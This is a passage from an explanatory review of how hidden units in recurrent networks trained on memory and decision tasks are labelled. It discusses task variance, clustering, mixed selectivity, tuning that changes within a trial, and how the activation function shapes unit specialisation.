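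Analyses often then group units with similar patterns into clusters. Driscoll and colleagues use hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly joins the most similar units or groups until all of them belong to one tree. They cut the tree into every number of clusters from 3 to 40 and keep the number with the highest silhouette score, so the method can't return a single cluster, even if the units form one continuous cloud. A result at the bottom of that range may mean that there are no real clusters. Comparing the units with artificial ones from a single cloud, as Posani and colleagues did for mouse neurons, would help to test whether this is so.

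Driscoll and colleagues call the resulting threshold arbitrary and say that they sometimes combined clusters from the same branch when they silenced them. They also report that their clustering results were robust to the choice of method. This robustness supports the broad grouping more than the exact borders between clusters, and a unit near a border could easily get a different label.

Another check is to randomly rotate the population's activity before computing FTV. A rotation replaces each unit with a weighted combination of units but preserves the distances between activity patterns. If one unit varies only in task A and another varies equally strongly but only in task B, their FTVs are +1 and −1. After a 45-degree rotation, both new units have an FTV of 0. If the real scores look no different from the rotated ones, the individual units are no more specialised than arbitrary mixtures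 of them.

#### Averaging and correlated variables

Averaging over conditions can hide a response, as it does for the unit with the pattern 10, 2, 2, 10. Researchers who analyse monkey recordings sometimes have to pool conditions, because noise makes variances estimated from a few trials unreliable. If they group trials only by the direction of the motion on the screen, for instance, they will miss a neuron that responds only to the motion's strength. Such pooling is rarely necessary for noise-free networks.

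When task variables are correlated, a unit can appear to respond to a variable it ignores. For example, a unit might respond only to the task, with activity 10 in task 1 and 2 in task 2. If 90% of the trials with cue A belong to task 1 and 90% of those with cue B belong to task 2, the unit's mean activity is 9.2 for cue A and 2.8 for cue B, so it looks strongly selective for the cue. Presenting all four combinations of task and cue equally often removes this false selectivity, because both means become 6.

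Variables that change slowly are harder to separate. Many studies have reported neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, that represent the value of an action. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, showed that even weak correlations over time in a neuron's activity can lead researchers to misidentify it as one of these neurons. For example, a neuron's activity might drift upwards during a session for an unrelated reason while the animal gradually learns that pressing the left lever is rewarded. Both rise together, so a statistical test that treats 300 trials as independent observations will probably find a significant relationship.

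*Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* agrees that slow fluctuations make action-value neurons hard to demonstrate rigorously. It describes Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's check, which compares a neuron's activity with behaviour from other sessions, where any correlation must be accidental. The same problem could arise in a network that carries its state over between trials, but not in one that starts every trial in the same state, because it can't drift from one trial to the next.

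#### Whole trials or separate periods

The original form of task variance averages over the whole trial after the first stimulus appears. Driscoll and colleagues instead compute it separately for each task period, reasoning that a change in the input changes the network's dynamics. For example, when the stimulus disappears, the network switches from processing it to remembering it, so the same units may serve a different function.

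The whole-trial version can hide this sort of difference. If a unit varies with the stimulus only during the stimulus period of task A and only during the equally long memory period of task B, its FTV can be exactly 0, which makes it look as if it has the same role in both tasks. Whole-trial averages also give more weight to longer periods. A unit with a variance of 0.1 during a half-second response period, and none in the preceding two seconds of stimulus and memory, has a whole-trial variance of only 0.02.

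### Labels that expire during a trial

A label that is correct for one period may be wrong a second later. Cueva, Ardalan and colleagues (2021) trained a network of 100 units to remember the orientations of two lines in *Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables*. Each trial consisted of the first line, a delay, the second line and another delay, after which the network output both orientations. They plotted each unit's activity for every combination of the two orientations, once in each delay.

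At any one time, most units looked easy to label because they responded to only one of the lines, but many changed their tuning between the delays. A unit that stored the first line during the first delay did not always store it during the second, so the label "stores the first line" was true of some units for only part of the trial.

Cueva and colleagues attribute the change in tuning to the input weights, which are the same for both lines and fixed after training. During the first delay, the units tuned to the first line have input weights that match their tuning, so inputs for similar orientations excite them and inputs for other orientations inhibit them. With the first line at 20° and the second at 50°, the second line would excite the units that represent 50° and could overwrite the memory of 20° if the units kept their tuning.

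By the second delay, the units' tuning to the first line no longer matched their input weights. The weights were the same, so the tuning must have changed. Cueva and colleagues conclude that this change moves the first memory and hides it from new input, while making room for the second line.

That explanation rests on the pattern of connections in a trained network. Stronger evidence comes from Zahorodnii, Mendoza-Halliday and colleagues (2025), who both trained networks and built them by hand in *Overcoming sensory-memory interference in working memory circuits*. The networks had to remember a direction while ignoring a distractor, a second direction that appeared during the delay. Networks trained without distractors remembered a direction to within 10° on average, but failed when a distractor appeared.

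In the 20 networks trained with distractors, most units changed their preferred direction between the cue and the end of the delay. Zahorodnii and colleagues measured how strongly the inputs excited units with a similar preferred direction. By the end of the delay, this excitation had fallen to an average of about 6% of its original strength, purely because the units' preferences had changed. A distractor therefore had a weaker and more diffuse effect on the memory.

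The hand-built networks show that a change of tuning can be enough to protect a memory. In one, each unit's preferred direction changed by a random amount between the cue and the delay. In another, some units kept their preferred directions and slightly fewer reversed theirs by 180°. Both networks retained the memory despite distractors. A reversing unit that responds most to 90° during the cue responds most to 270° during the delay, so the label "90° unit" is wrong by 180° during the delay.

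Two other hand-built networks used static strategies instead of changing their tuning, and did about as well. One blocked new input once it held a memory, and the other had recurrent weights much stronger than its input weights. Whether a label lasts through the delay can therefore depend on which solution a network learned, and you can't tell which one from good performance alone.

Recordings from monkeys provide some evidence of similar changes. Zahorodnii and colleagues found that recordings from the medial superior temporal area, a visual region where sensory and memory signals meet, best matched a combination of blocked input and reversed tuning. *Minimally dependent activity subspaces* classified cells in the prefrontal cortex by their responses to seven target locations in two successive delays. It counted 43.9% as mixed, with an interaction between location and delay, meaning that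 their tuning to location changed between the delays.

More recent work on networks finds changes in the population as a whole. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) trained networks to remember two inputs in sequence. The networks' activity lay on a torus, a surface with one circular dimension for each remembered item, and the torus's geometry changed during the trial.

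A researcher can test whether a unit's label holds for only part of the task by including the task period as a variable in the model of main effects and interactions. If the unit's tuning to the orientation of the first line changes between delays, the model will have an interaction between orientation and period. The label can then specify the period, as in "stores the first line during the first delay".

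### What task variance leaves out

Task variance would miss many of these changes, even with a separate value for each period. If a unit's activity is 0.8 for one orientation and 0.2 for another in the first delay, and these values swap in the second, its variance is 0.09 both times. Task variance measures how much the activity varies, but not which stimulus produces which response. In MemoryAnti, where the correct response is opposite to the stimulus, a unit that stores the cue and a unit that prepares the response can have identical task variances. To tell them apart, the researcher has to plot the recorded activity against the stimulus.

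Task variance misses units that respond to the task but not to the stimulus. A unit with an activity of 1 throughout task 1 and 0 throughout task 2 identifies the task perfectly, but its activity doesn't vary with the stimulus in either task, so both of its task variances are zero. Its fractional task variance (FTV) is therefore zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A threshold on variance would exclude the unit as if it were inactive, although the main-effects model would show a large effect of task.

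Task variance is also only indirect evidence that the network uses a unit. Driscoll and colleagues argue that it is informative in their networks because training penalised activity away from zero, so any such activity probably helped with the task. This argument doesn't apply to networks trained without such a penalty, and even with one, a unit with larger variance isn't necessarily more important.

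Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a feedforward network (one without recurrent connections) that learned to report two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It reported both perfectly on new inputs, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only about 5%.

The same bias appeared in single units. Most responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard feature usually varied more with the easy one. A researcher who labelled each unit by its largest source of variance would call many of these mixed units "easy feature units" and could miss units the network needs for the hard feature. The bias arises partly because networks tend to learn easy features first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first,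 the gap between the two features narrowed.

Those experiments did not use recurrent networks on memory tasks, but similar biases also appeared in transformers and convolutional networks, so recurrent networks may have them too. If they do, FTV could favour the easier of two tasks. Testing directly whether a network uses a unit for a task requires silencing the unit, and the results can disagree with FTV. When Saha and colleagues used FTV to assign the units of a tanh network to two tasks, silencing either group did not selectively impair its own task.

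## What hidden units look like after training on memory tasks

Hidden units in networks trained on memory tasks respond to mixtures of variables, as many prefrontal neurons do. Random networks with untrained recurrent weights also mix variables, so this similarity is weaker evidence that trained networks resemble prefrontal cortex than it seems. The effect of training is easier to see in networks that learn many tasks, where groups of units come to specialise in processes that several tasks share.

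### Networks trained on one task

Zhang, Liu and Chen (2021), in *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation*, trained 20 networks of 256 softplus units on the context-dependent decision task, with a delay added. A cue indicates for 400 milliseconds whether colour or motion will matter. It then disappears, and the coloured moving dots appear 800 milliseconds later. The network has to remember the rule to judge the dots, whereas in Driscoll and colleagues' networks the rule input stays on for the whole trial.

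The time step and the time constant are both 20 milliseconds, so $\alpha$ in the update equation is 1. A unit's previous state therefore affects its next state only through the recurrent weights, including the unit's connection to itself. The memory of the cue has to pass through those weights 40 times to last through the delay.

Some units in the trained networks had pure selectivity. For example, one responded mainly to the colour cue and another to leftward motion. Zhang and colleagues also describe four groups as mixed. About 11.6% of units responded to both context cues, 11.3% to both colours, 21.8% to both directions of motion, and 21.6% to a context cue and a stimulus.

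These figures add up to 66%, but only the last group is mixed in Tye and colleagues' sense. The units in the other three groups respond to both values of a single variable. A unit that is equally active for red and green dots doesn't distinguish the colours. By the stricter definition, about a fifth of the units were mixed, which is a third of the 66%.

The grouping also doesn't distinguish linear from nonlinear mixing. A unit that is active after the colour cue and again when red dots appear may add two separate responses, or it may respond to red only when the cue was colour. The task requires some units to combine rule and stimulus nonlinearly, but the percentages don't show how many do.

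Zhang and colleagues measured how fast the population's activity changed and found that mixed units behaved differently from pure ones during the delay. Among units selective only for the cue, the rate of change fell steadily from the cue period to the end of the delay. Among mixed units, it jumped when the cue disappeared and then dropped quickly, so most of the change at the start of the delay came from them. Labelling a mixed unit from the cue period alone is therefore riskier than labelling a pure one that way.

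Mixing can be far more extensive than this. Fanthomme and Monasson (2020), in *Low-Dimensional Manifolds Support Multiplexed Integrations in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks of 1,000 units to keep several running totals at once. Each output must equal the sum of the numbers from its own input channel, with older numbers slowly fading. In one setting, the total keeps 99.5% of its value at each step, so a number still counts for about 61% of its original value after 100 steps.

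Nothing in this task connects the channels. The correct total for channel 1 never depends on channel 2, so a separate group of units for each total would work perfectly well. Instead, every unit carried information about all the totals. With two totals, $y_1$ and $y_2$, the activity of a ReLU unit was

$$h_i = \max(0,\; a_i\,y_1 + b_i\,y_2)$$

where the weights $a_i$ and $b_i$ differ from unit to unit. If both weights are 1 and each total is either 1 or −1, the unit's activity is 2 when both totals are positive and 0 otherwise. The ReLU has given it nonlinear mixed selectivity that the task didn't require.

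The ratio of the two weights varied continuously from unit to unit. When $a_i$ and $b_i$ were plotted as the coordinates of an arrow, the arrows of the ReLU units pointed evenly in all directions. Labelling each unit by the total with the larger weight would therefore put an arbitrary border between "total 1 units" and "total 2 units", as would any other dividing line. In networks with a sigmoid activation function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, the arrows bunched around the two axes, where a unit responds mostly to one total.

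These networks also show that every unit can have mixed selectivity without the high dimensionality that Rigotti and colleagues found in monkeys. The summed inputs to all 1,000 units lay close to a space with very few dimensions, only as many as there were totals. The activation function then bends that space, which can add dimensions.

Fanthomme and Monasson also tested where the mixing came from. In their standard networks, every input and output has random connections to every unit. They divided the units into separate groups and connected each group to the input and output of just one channel. These networks showed no mixing after training, and their recurrent weights linked units only within the same group. When a few units had connections to both channels, only those units mixed. Removing the restriction from either the inputs or the outputs alone brought mixing back.

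None of this had much effect on accuracy or the course of learning. "Stores total 1" can therefore be a complete label in one network and an incomplete one in another, even though both do the same task equally well. Fanthomme and Monasson argue that training is much more likely to arrive at a mixed solution when the connections to the inputs and outputs have no structure, because mixed solutions are then much more numerous than pure ones.

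### Random networks mix too

If mixed solutions are so common, a network might not need training to mix variables. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* (Enel, Procyk and colleagues, 2016) provides a baseline using a reservoir, a recurrent network whose recurrent weights are random and fixed. Training changes only the weights from the reservoir's units to the outputs. In this model the outputs also feed back into the reservoir, so training still affects the units' activity indirectly.

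The reservoir had 1,000 tanh units and performed a task that two monkeys had also learned. One of four targets on a screen gives a reward. The monkey searches for it by trial and error, chooses it again on the next few trials, and then sees a signal that the rewarded target is about to change. The analysis covered two main variables, the monkey's chosen target and the task phase (search or repeat). No input shows the phase directly, so the network has to infer it from earlier trials. The network made almost no errors when it had learned to search the targets in a fixed circular order.

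Enel and colleagues applied the same analysis of variance to the reservoir and to 85 neurons from the monkeys' dorsal anterior cingulate cortex. This area is on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, separate from the lateral prefrontal cortex that Rigotti and colleagues recorded. The table shows the share of units or neurons with each significant effect. "Period" means the part of the trial, such as just before or after feedback.

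| Effect | Reservoir, no noise | Reservoir, noisy inputs | Monkey neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase | 97.5% | 88.5% | 67.1% |
| Choice | 99.8% | 95.5% | 57.6% |
| Phase × choice | 99.9% | 74.2% | 32.9% |
| Phase × choice × period | 99.2% | 14.7% | 16.5% |

Almost every unit of the random network (99.9%) had nonlinear mixed selectivity, compared with a third of the neurons. Without noise the test can detect very small effects, so some of these interactions may have been small. Adding noise to the inputs brought the percentages closer to the monkeys', with the percentage for the three-way interaction falling fastest. But the network performed poorly with that much noise, so the noisy version isn't a working model of what the monkeys did.

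Random connections and a curved activation function are therefore enough to produce mixed selectivity, so we can't conclude from the 21.6% in Zhang and colleagues' networks that learning created the mixing or that the networks work like cortex. A comparison with the same networks before training would help, but Zhang and colleagues gave the proportions of mixed units only for trained networks. They did make this comparison for another property, the tendency of units to reach their peak activity one after another during the delay. This sequence was stronger in trained networks, and so were the connections from earlier-peaking to later-peaking units.

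The particular mixtures that appear may be a better sign of learning. In the monkeys' task, the first reward of a search is especially informative because it signals that the monkey should stop searching. A neuron that responds to this reward, but not to later rewards or to errors, combines reward with phase in a useful way. Among neurons that responded to feedback, 12% of 146 in one monkey and 24% of 88 in the other responded this way. In the reservoir, about 0.2% of units did so after correction for multiple tests, no more than expected by chance.

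The two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable, because the reservoir's figure is a share of all units and the monkeys' figures include only neurons that responded to feedback, but the gap may still reflect learning. Enel and colleagues could train an output to detect the first reward in all 30 of their simulated networks, so the information was present in the reservoir, but it was spread thinly over many units. They suggest that learning may have strengthened it in the monkeys' neurons. Lindsay and colleagues' model also supports a role for learning, since it fitted prefrontal recordings better with Hebbian learning.

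### Clusters in networks trained on 20 tasks

A network that does one task can't show whether its units specialise in particular tasks. Driscoll and colleagues built on work from 2019 that introduced task variance and FTV and applied them to networks trained on 20 tasks. The main example network had 256 softplus units. Its tasks belonged to five families:

- respond in the direction of a stimulus
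- respond in the opposite direction (the "anti" tasks)
- choose the stronger of two simultaneous stimuli
- choose the stronger of two stimuli separated by a delay
- decide whether two successive stimuli match

Training presented the tasks in random order, with the two context-dependent decision tasks appearing five times as often as the others. Without the extra trials, the networks got stuck on a simpler solution, adding the two channels regardless of the rule.

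The trained network fell between having separate units for each task and having every unit take part in every task. The researchers grouped the units by their normalised task variances and found about 15 clusters. The activity of each cluster varied with the stimulus in a subset of the tasks, and a single task could involve several clusters.

The subsets made sense. One cluster was selective in the anti tasks. Two others were selective in decision tasks, one for stimuli in the first channel and one for stimuli in the second. A fourth was selective both when the network compared simultaneous stimuli and when it compared a remembered stimulus with a later one, which suggests that the two kinds of decision rely partly on the same mechanism. A separate analysis by task period found a cluster whose activity varied during the response but not during the stimulus, and which presumably helps generate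 responses. Silencing whole clusters impaired performance on particular groups of tasks.

"Anti unit" is therefore a better label for a unit in the first of these clusters than the name of any one task, but it is still incomplete. Units in the same cluster can prefer different stimulus directions, which task variance does not measure, and they have different incoming and outgoing weights as a result.

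The clustering method always returns at least two clusters, and many networks with other activation functions gave exactly two, so a count of about 15 is informative. The FTV distributions also looked clearly different after the rotation check, which supports real specialisation.

### Five patterns for pairs of tasks

Twenty tasks make 190 pairs, and each pair has its own distribution of FTV over the units. The researchers described five typical shapes:

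| Pattern | Example pair | FTV distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | An anti task, and a decision between simultaneous stimuli in channel 1 | Peaks near −1 and +1, with few units between |
| Inclusive | Decisions in channel 1 between simultaneous stimuli, and between successive stimuli | Strongly skewed to one side |
| Mixed | A decision with stimuli in channel 1 only, and the same decision with channel 2 to ignore | One broad peak around 0 |
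| Disjoint-equal | Context-dependent decisions about channel 1, and about channel 2 | Peaks near −1, 0 and +1 |
| Disjoint-mixed | Respond if two stimuli are in the same category, and respond if they are not | Peaks at both ends, and a broad spread between |

In the disjoint pair, the two tasks used mostly separate units. In the inclusive pair, every unit that was selective in the simultaneous task was also selective in the successive one, and some units were selective only in the successive task. One would expect this if comparing successive stimuli takes the same decision process as comparing simultaneous ones, plus a memory of the first stimulus.

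These categories are informal, and some of the 190 distributions could probably fit more than one. The shapes seem reliable, however, because for the example pairs, the distribution in one network closely matched the average over 20 independently trained networks.

The connection weights explain the three peaks of the disjoint-equal pair. One group of units receives strongly tuned input from channel 1, and the rule input for the channel 2 task inhibits it, so it is silent when channel 1 is irrelevant. A second group is connected in the same way, with the channels swapped. A third group, which is active in both tasks, receives tuned input from both channels and input from the other two groups. Units in this shared group have an FTV near 0, and each can combine evidence from both channels.

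### The same analysis by task period

Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on 15 of the tasks and computed each unit's task variance separately for each task period. They arranged the normalised variances in a matrix, with a row for each task period and a column for each unit, then sorted the rows and columns so that similar ones were next to each other.

In their example network of 128 units, the sorted matrix had clear blocks, in which a group of units varied strongly in a group of similar periods. The blocks often spanned several tasks. For instance, there were two separate blocks for responding, one for tasks in which the network must react as soon as the stimulus arrives and one for tasks in which it responds from memory. Labelling the units in both blocks "response units" would hide this difference.

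The network also used different units for different kinds of memory. Tasks that required it to remember an exact direction shared a group of units during the memory period. Two category tasks, which required it to remember only whether the first stimulus was below or above 180°, used other units, and the network's activity settled into one of two states, one for each category. Stimuli at 20° and 100° led to the same state, while 100° and 200° led to different ones. A researcher who tested only 100° and 200° might label a unit "stores the direction" when it stores the category.

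Three tasks had a period that formed its own group, with no counterpart in another task. In these tasks, the network had to react immediately in the opposite direction, respond when a second stimulus matched the first, or respond when the second stimulus was opposite to the first. The same tasks tended to stand apart in networks with other settings.

Blocks could also arise without any learning. Two memory periods have similar inputs, for example, so even a random network might respond to them in similar ways. Driscoll and colleagues checked this in three steps:

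1. For each network, they correlated every row of the matrix with every other row. This gives a table of which task periods involve similar units.
2. They made the same table for trained and untrained networks, with the task periods always in the same order.
3. They measured how well each table correlated with those of the trained networks.

The comparison doesn't require matching units between networks, which would be impossible because unit 17 in one network has no particular relation to unit 17 in another. It covered 48 combinations of settings, with three networks for each. The trained networks' tables resembled one another more than they resembled the untrained networks' tables. So learning, and not only the inputs and the network's design, must have influenced which periods share units. The untrained units may still have mixed variables just as much.

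The 15-task result is only partly independent of the 20-task one, because the tasks and the type of network are similar. Driscoll and colleagues described each stimulus with two numbers instead of a ring of 32 input units, added much more input noise, made the lengths of the periods less predictable and used a different clustering method. The clusters still appeared. But the tasks were still built from a small set of repeated parts, such as remembering and responding in the opposite direction, and Driscoll and colleagues think this is probably why the networks became modular. Tasks with less in common might not produce the same clusters.

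### How units can be both mixed and clustered

A unit is mixed if more than one variable affects its response, and a population of mixed units can still be clustered, meaning that their response profiles fall into groups. For example, if 20 units all respond to channel 1 stimuli only when the rule makes channel 1 relevant, each unit is mixed and together they form a tight cluster. Kaufman and colleagues distinguish this categorical mixed selectivity from the category-free kind.

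The definition of FTV makes the connection closer. Suppose two tasks use the same stimuli, and a unit's activity is the sum of a response to the stimulus and a response to the task. Within one task, the task's contribution is the same for every stimulus, so it doesn't affect the variance. The unit then has the same task variance in both tasks, and its FTV is 0. An FTV other than 0 therefore requires an interaction between stimulus and task. Four invented units illustrate this, with cues A and B as the stimuli:

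| Activity (A1, A2, B1, B2) | Selectivity | Interaction | FTV (task 1, task 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 2, 2 | Pure | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 7, 5, 2 | Linear mixed | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | Nonlinear mixed | 8 | +1 |
| 10, 2, 2, 10 | Nonlinear mixed | 16 | 0 |

The third unit distinguishes the cues only in task 1, so it looks perfectly specialised for that task and also has nonlinear mixed selectivity. The fourth has a large interaction but an FTV of 0, so a unit with nonlinear mixed selectivity need not look specialised.

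The two context-dependent decision tasks meet the condition because their inputs differ only in the rule. The units at the two ends of their FTV distribution must therefore combine stimulus and rule nonlinearly. The analysis of variance that Dang and colleagues used on neurons would classify these units as nonlinear mixed, while FTV would classify them as specialised, and both labels would be correct. In FTV, "mixed" instead describes units that vary to a similar degree in both tasks, some of which could be pure.

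A label can describe both a unit's specialisation and its mixing. For a unit in the first private group, "channel 1 unit" is incomplete, but "responds to channel 1 stimuli when channel 1 is relevant" covers both. If the unit also prefers stimuli near 90°, the label can add that.

Posani and colleagues found no clusters in the prefrontal areas of mice, but their mice did only one task. The clusters in the trained networks are groups of units that vary in the same subset of many tasks, and recordings from a single task can't reveal such groups. The mouse data therefore don't rule out this kind of specialisation in prefrontal cortex.

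## Why activation function and training order change the result

The clusters in the 20-task networks depended on the activation function. Those networks had softplus units. When the same researchers tried tanh units, most of the networks that learned all 20 tasks had no clear clusters. A label like "anti unit" can therefore fit many units in one network and hardly any in another that performs the same tasks.

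### A sweep over 256 settings

The researchers trained 256 networks, one for each combination of these settings:

- activation function: softplus, ReLU, tanh or rectified tanh, which replaces tanh's negative values with zero
- architecture: a standard recurrent network or a gated one (a GRU), in which extra learned values control how fast each unit updates
- starting weights: two types
- penalty on large weights: four strengths, including none
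- penalty on large activity: four strengths, including none

They then counted the clusters in every network that reached 90% accuracy on every task, using a method that could return any number from 2 to 30. More than 80% of the softplus and ReLU networks had over five clusters. About 80% of the tanh and rectified tanh networks had two, the minimum, which may mean that they had no real clusters. No other setting had nearly as large an effect.

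Fractional task variance (FTV) showed a similar pattern. In the tanh networks, the FTV distribution for a pair of tasks typically had a single narrow peak, meaning that units varied about equally in both tasks. This held even for task pairs where the softplus networks used mostly separate units.

Every result for tanh and rectified tanh comes from a gated network, because no standard network with those units learned all 20 tasks. Gating made little difference to the number of clusters in softplus and ReLU networks, so it probably isn't the cause of the difference between activation functions. However, the sweep can't rule out an effect of gating in combination with an activation function that has an upper limit.

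### The cost of mixing two variables

Driscoll and colleagues' explanation is that computations that could interfere with each other need to use orthogonal directions (at right angles in the space of population activity). Many sets of directions would work. For example, each computation could have its own units, or each could use a different weighted combination of the same units. But if activity can't be negative and training penalises it, the penalty is lowest when each computation has its own units.

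Suppose two units have to represent two independent variables, $x$ and $y$, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. If one unit's activity equals $x$ and the other's equals $y$, each has a mean squared activity of 1/3, so the total is about 0.67.

Now rotate the activity by 45 degrees, so that the units carry $(x+y)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(x-y)/\sqrt{2}$. A readout can still recover both variables, and the total is still 0.67. However, the second unit's activity now runs from −0.71 to 0.71, which is impossible for a unit that can't go below zero. Adding a constant of 0.71 solves this, but raises the cost by 0.71², or 0.5:

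$$\left\langle \frac{(x+y)^2}{2} \right\rangle + \left\langle \frac{(x-y+1)^2}{2} \right\rangle = \frac{7}{12} + \frac{7}{12} \approx 1.17$$

Smaller rotations also increase the total. For an angle $\theta$ of up to 90 degrees, it is $\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{2}\sin 2\theta$, which is already 0.84 at 10 degrees.

If the units can take negative values, the network can represent the same variables on a range from −0.5 to 0.5, with a mean of zero. The total squared activity is then 0.17 at every angle, because no unit needs a constant to keep it above zero. A penalty on squared activity therefore does not favor one unit per variable in such a network, so labels for single units would fit only by chance.

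#### When mixing is cheaper

*Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) showed, in theory and in experiments, why non-negative activity makes single units selective for single factors. Its proof covered statistically independent variables. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, extended it to variables that depend on each other. They analysed a linear network that must reproduce its input variables exactly while keeping its activity non-negative and its activity and weights as small as possible.

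They found that the most important factor is which combinations of extreme values occur. A mixed unit needs a constant large enough to keep its activity from going negative. If both variables can take the values that lower its activity most at the same time, the constant has to offset their combined effect. If that combination never occurs, a smaller constant is enough, and mixing may become the more efficient option.

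For example, $x$ and $y$ might only take values inside a diamond whose corners are the midpoints of the unit square's sides. One variable can then be at an extreme only when the other is 0.5. If the values are spread evenly over the diamond, the two variables are still uncorrelated. But the total mean squared activity is now 0.58 with one unit per variable and only 0.33 with the 45-degree mixture.

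Dorrell and colleagues also tested the idea in nonlinear networks. They trained recurrent ReLU networks to reproduce the activity of randomly connected tanh networks, and controlled which combinations of activity occurred. When they made the variables correlated but kept the extreme combinations, the ReLU units stayed mostly specialised. When they removed the extreme combinations, the units became mixed. In a feedforward ReLU network that reported two properties of an image, the units separated the properties with the non-negativity constraint and the penalties, but not without them.

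The training data alone can determine whether a label fits a hidden unit. In one experiment, linear recurrent networks moved through simulated rooms and had to report both their own position and their displacement from a reward. Separate units represented position and reward when the reward's location was random in at least some of the rooms, but units mixed the two when the reward was always in one of two fixed places. The required outputs were the same in both cases.

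Correlated variables can also create apparent mixing. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit represented only one object. The units for the third object would look mixed to a researcher who knew about only the other two.

### Where the explanation falls short

This account does not easily explain the results for rectified tanh. The function runs from 0 to 1, so the calculation applies to it as much as to ReLU. Yet most rectified tanh networks in the sweep had only two clusters, like the tanh networks.

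If penalising activity drives variables onto separate units, networks with a strong penalty should have clearer clusters than networks without one. In the sweep, however, the strength of the penalty had little effect on the number of clusters. The sweep penalised absolute activity instead of squared activity, but that difference can't explain the result, because with non-negative units the 45-degree rotation also raises the absolute-activity penalty, from 1 to 1.41.

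Driscoll and colleagues got a different result for rectified tanh. They measured sparsity, the share of entries in the matrix of task variances that are below 15% of the maximum. The matrices were sparse in networks with softplus or rectified tanh units but not in networks with tanh units, as the explanation predicts.

The two results may be compatible, because sparsity and clustering are different properties. Suppose each unit's activity varies in only three of 15 task periods, chosen at random for that unit. Then each unit has zero variance in 80% of the periods, but the units don't form groups. Driscoll and colleagues also trained their networks differently, using fewer tasks, simpler inputs and a penalty on squared activity.

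The argument about the activity penalty therefore explains why softplus and tanh networks differ, but not why rectified tanh networks had so few clusters in the sweep. An upper limit on activity might force a network to spread each computation over more units, since no single unit can respond strongly. The sweep can't test this because all its rectified tanh results come from gated networks. It is also unclear why networks with no activity penalty formed clusters. Driscoll and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself could contribute to this kind of organisation.

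A network can be organised even when its units form few clusters. Driscoll and colleagues found similar groupings of tasks in tanh networks, but along directions that combine many units.

A different activation rule can guarantee that labels fit single units. In *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning*, Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein (2026) studied a feedforward network with a layer of winner-take-all groups. In each group, the unit with the largest input has an activity of 1 and the others have 0. The authors assumed that the data depend on several hidden variables, such as colour and position, and that the layer has one group per variable and one unit per category. They proved that if such a network performs enough varied tasks perfectly, every unit in the layer stands for exactly one category.

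The guarantee depends on successful training, and in the first test only three of five networks solved the tasks perfectly. The rule also has to be strict, because a softer version, in which several units in a group could be partly active, did not produce units that each stood for one category.

### Different circuits for the same task

The activation function can also change how a network solves a task. In *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, Tolmachev and Engel (2025) compared networks of ReLU, tanh and sigmoid units, with and without Dale's law, which requires a unit's outgoing connections to be all excitatory or all inhibitory. They trained 100 networks of 100 units for each of these six architectures. The networks learned three tasks, including a context-dependent decision between motion and colour, and reached similar accuracy.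 The main analysis covered the best 50 networks of each type, and the other 50 gave similar results.

Tolmachev and Engel reduced each unit's activity across all time steps and trials to a few numbers, then plotted the units so that those with similar responses were close together. In the context-dependent task, the ReLU and sigmoid units formed a cross. Units along one arm have the same response pattern at different strengths, at least in the two dimensions of the plot. A single label could cover a whole arm, but no gap along the arms separated clearly selective units from weakly selective ones. Most tanh units were in one large central cluster, with a few far away.

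Imposing Dale's law changed the selectivity of ReLU and sigmoid units, but not of tanh units. This makes sense because an "excitatory" tanh unit inhibits its neighbours whenever its activity is negative.

#### What remains without training

As controls, Tolmachev and Engel shuffled the connections of each trained network, which keeps its weights but destroys their arrangement, and analysed networks with random, untrained weights. In both controls, the selectivity of tanh units already differed from that of ReLU and sigmoid units, and training increased the difference.

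Part of the difference in selectivity between two trained networks comes from the activation function alone, so the difference is weak evidence that they learned different things. Similarly, random connections alone gave mixed selectivity to almost every unit in Enel and colleagues' reservoir.

The networks' fixed points, the states where a network stays while its input is constant, are better evidence of learning. Their arrangement differed between activation functions in the trained networks but hardly differed in the shuffled and random ones.

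#### Inhibition or saturation

To find out how the networks ignored the irrelevant stimulus, Tolmachev and Engel fitted a small circuit of eight nodes to each of the ten best networks of each type. Each node stands for a weighted combination of units. The circuits showed two different solutions.

In ReLU and sigmoid networks, the context inhibits the nodes for the irrelevant stimulus. Suppose that when motion is relevant, the context lowers the input of the colour node in a ReLU network by 2. A colour stimulus that adds 1 then leaves the node silent, so colour doesn't affect the choice.

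Tanh networks use saturation, the flattening of the activation function at both ends. The context pushes the relevant node towards −1 and the irrelevant node towards +1, so that their effects on the output cancel. For example, if their inputs are −2 and 2, their activities are −0.96 and 0.96. A stimulus that adds 2 to the relevant node's input raises its activity to 0, a change of 0.96. Adding 2 to the irrelevant node's input raises its activity by less than 0.04.

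In this second solution, the colour node is most active when the network is ignoring colour, so a researcher who took high activity as a sign that the node was processing colour would be wrong. Task variance would not reveal the mistake, because silent and saturated nodes both vary very little with the stimulus. Two networks could therefore have identical FTV distributions and still ignore the irrelevant stimulus in different ways.

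The small circuits are simplifications that captured, on average, between 71% and 92% of the variance in the networks' activity, depending on the architecture. But they led to a prediction that Tolmachev and Engel could test on the full networks. A strong enough irrelevant stimulus should overcome inhibition, but not saturation. In the ReLU example, a colour stimulus that adds 3 would outweigh the inhibition of 2 and make the node active. In the tanh example, a stronger stimulus would only push the node further into the flat part of the curve.

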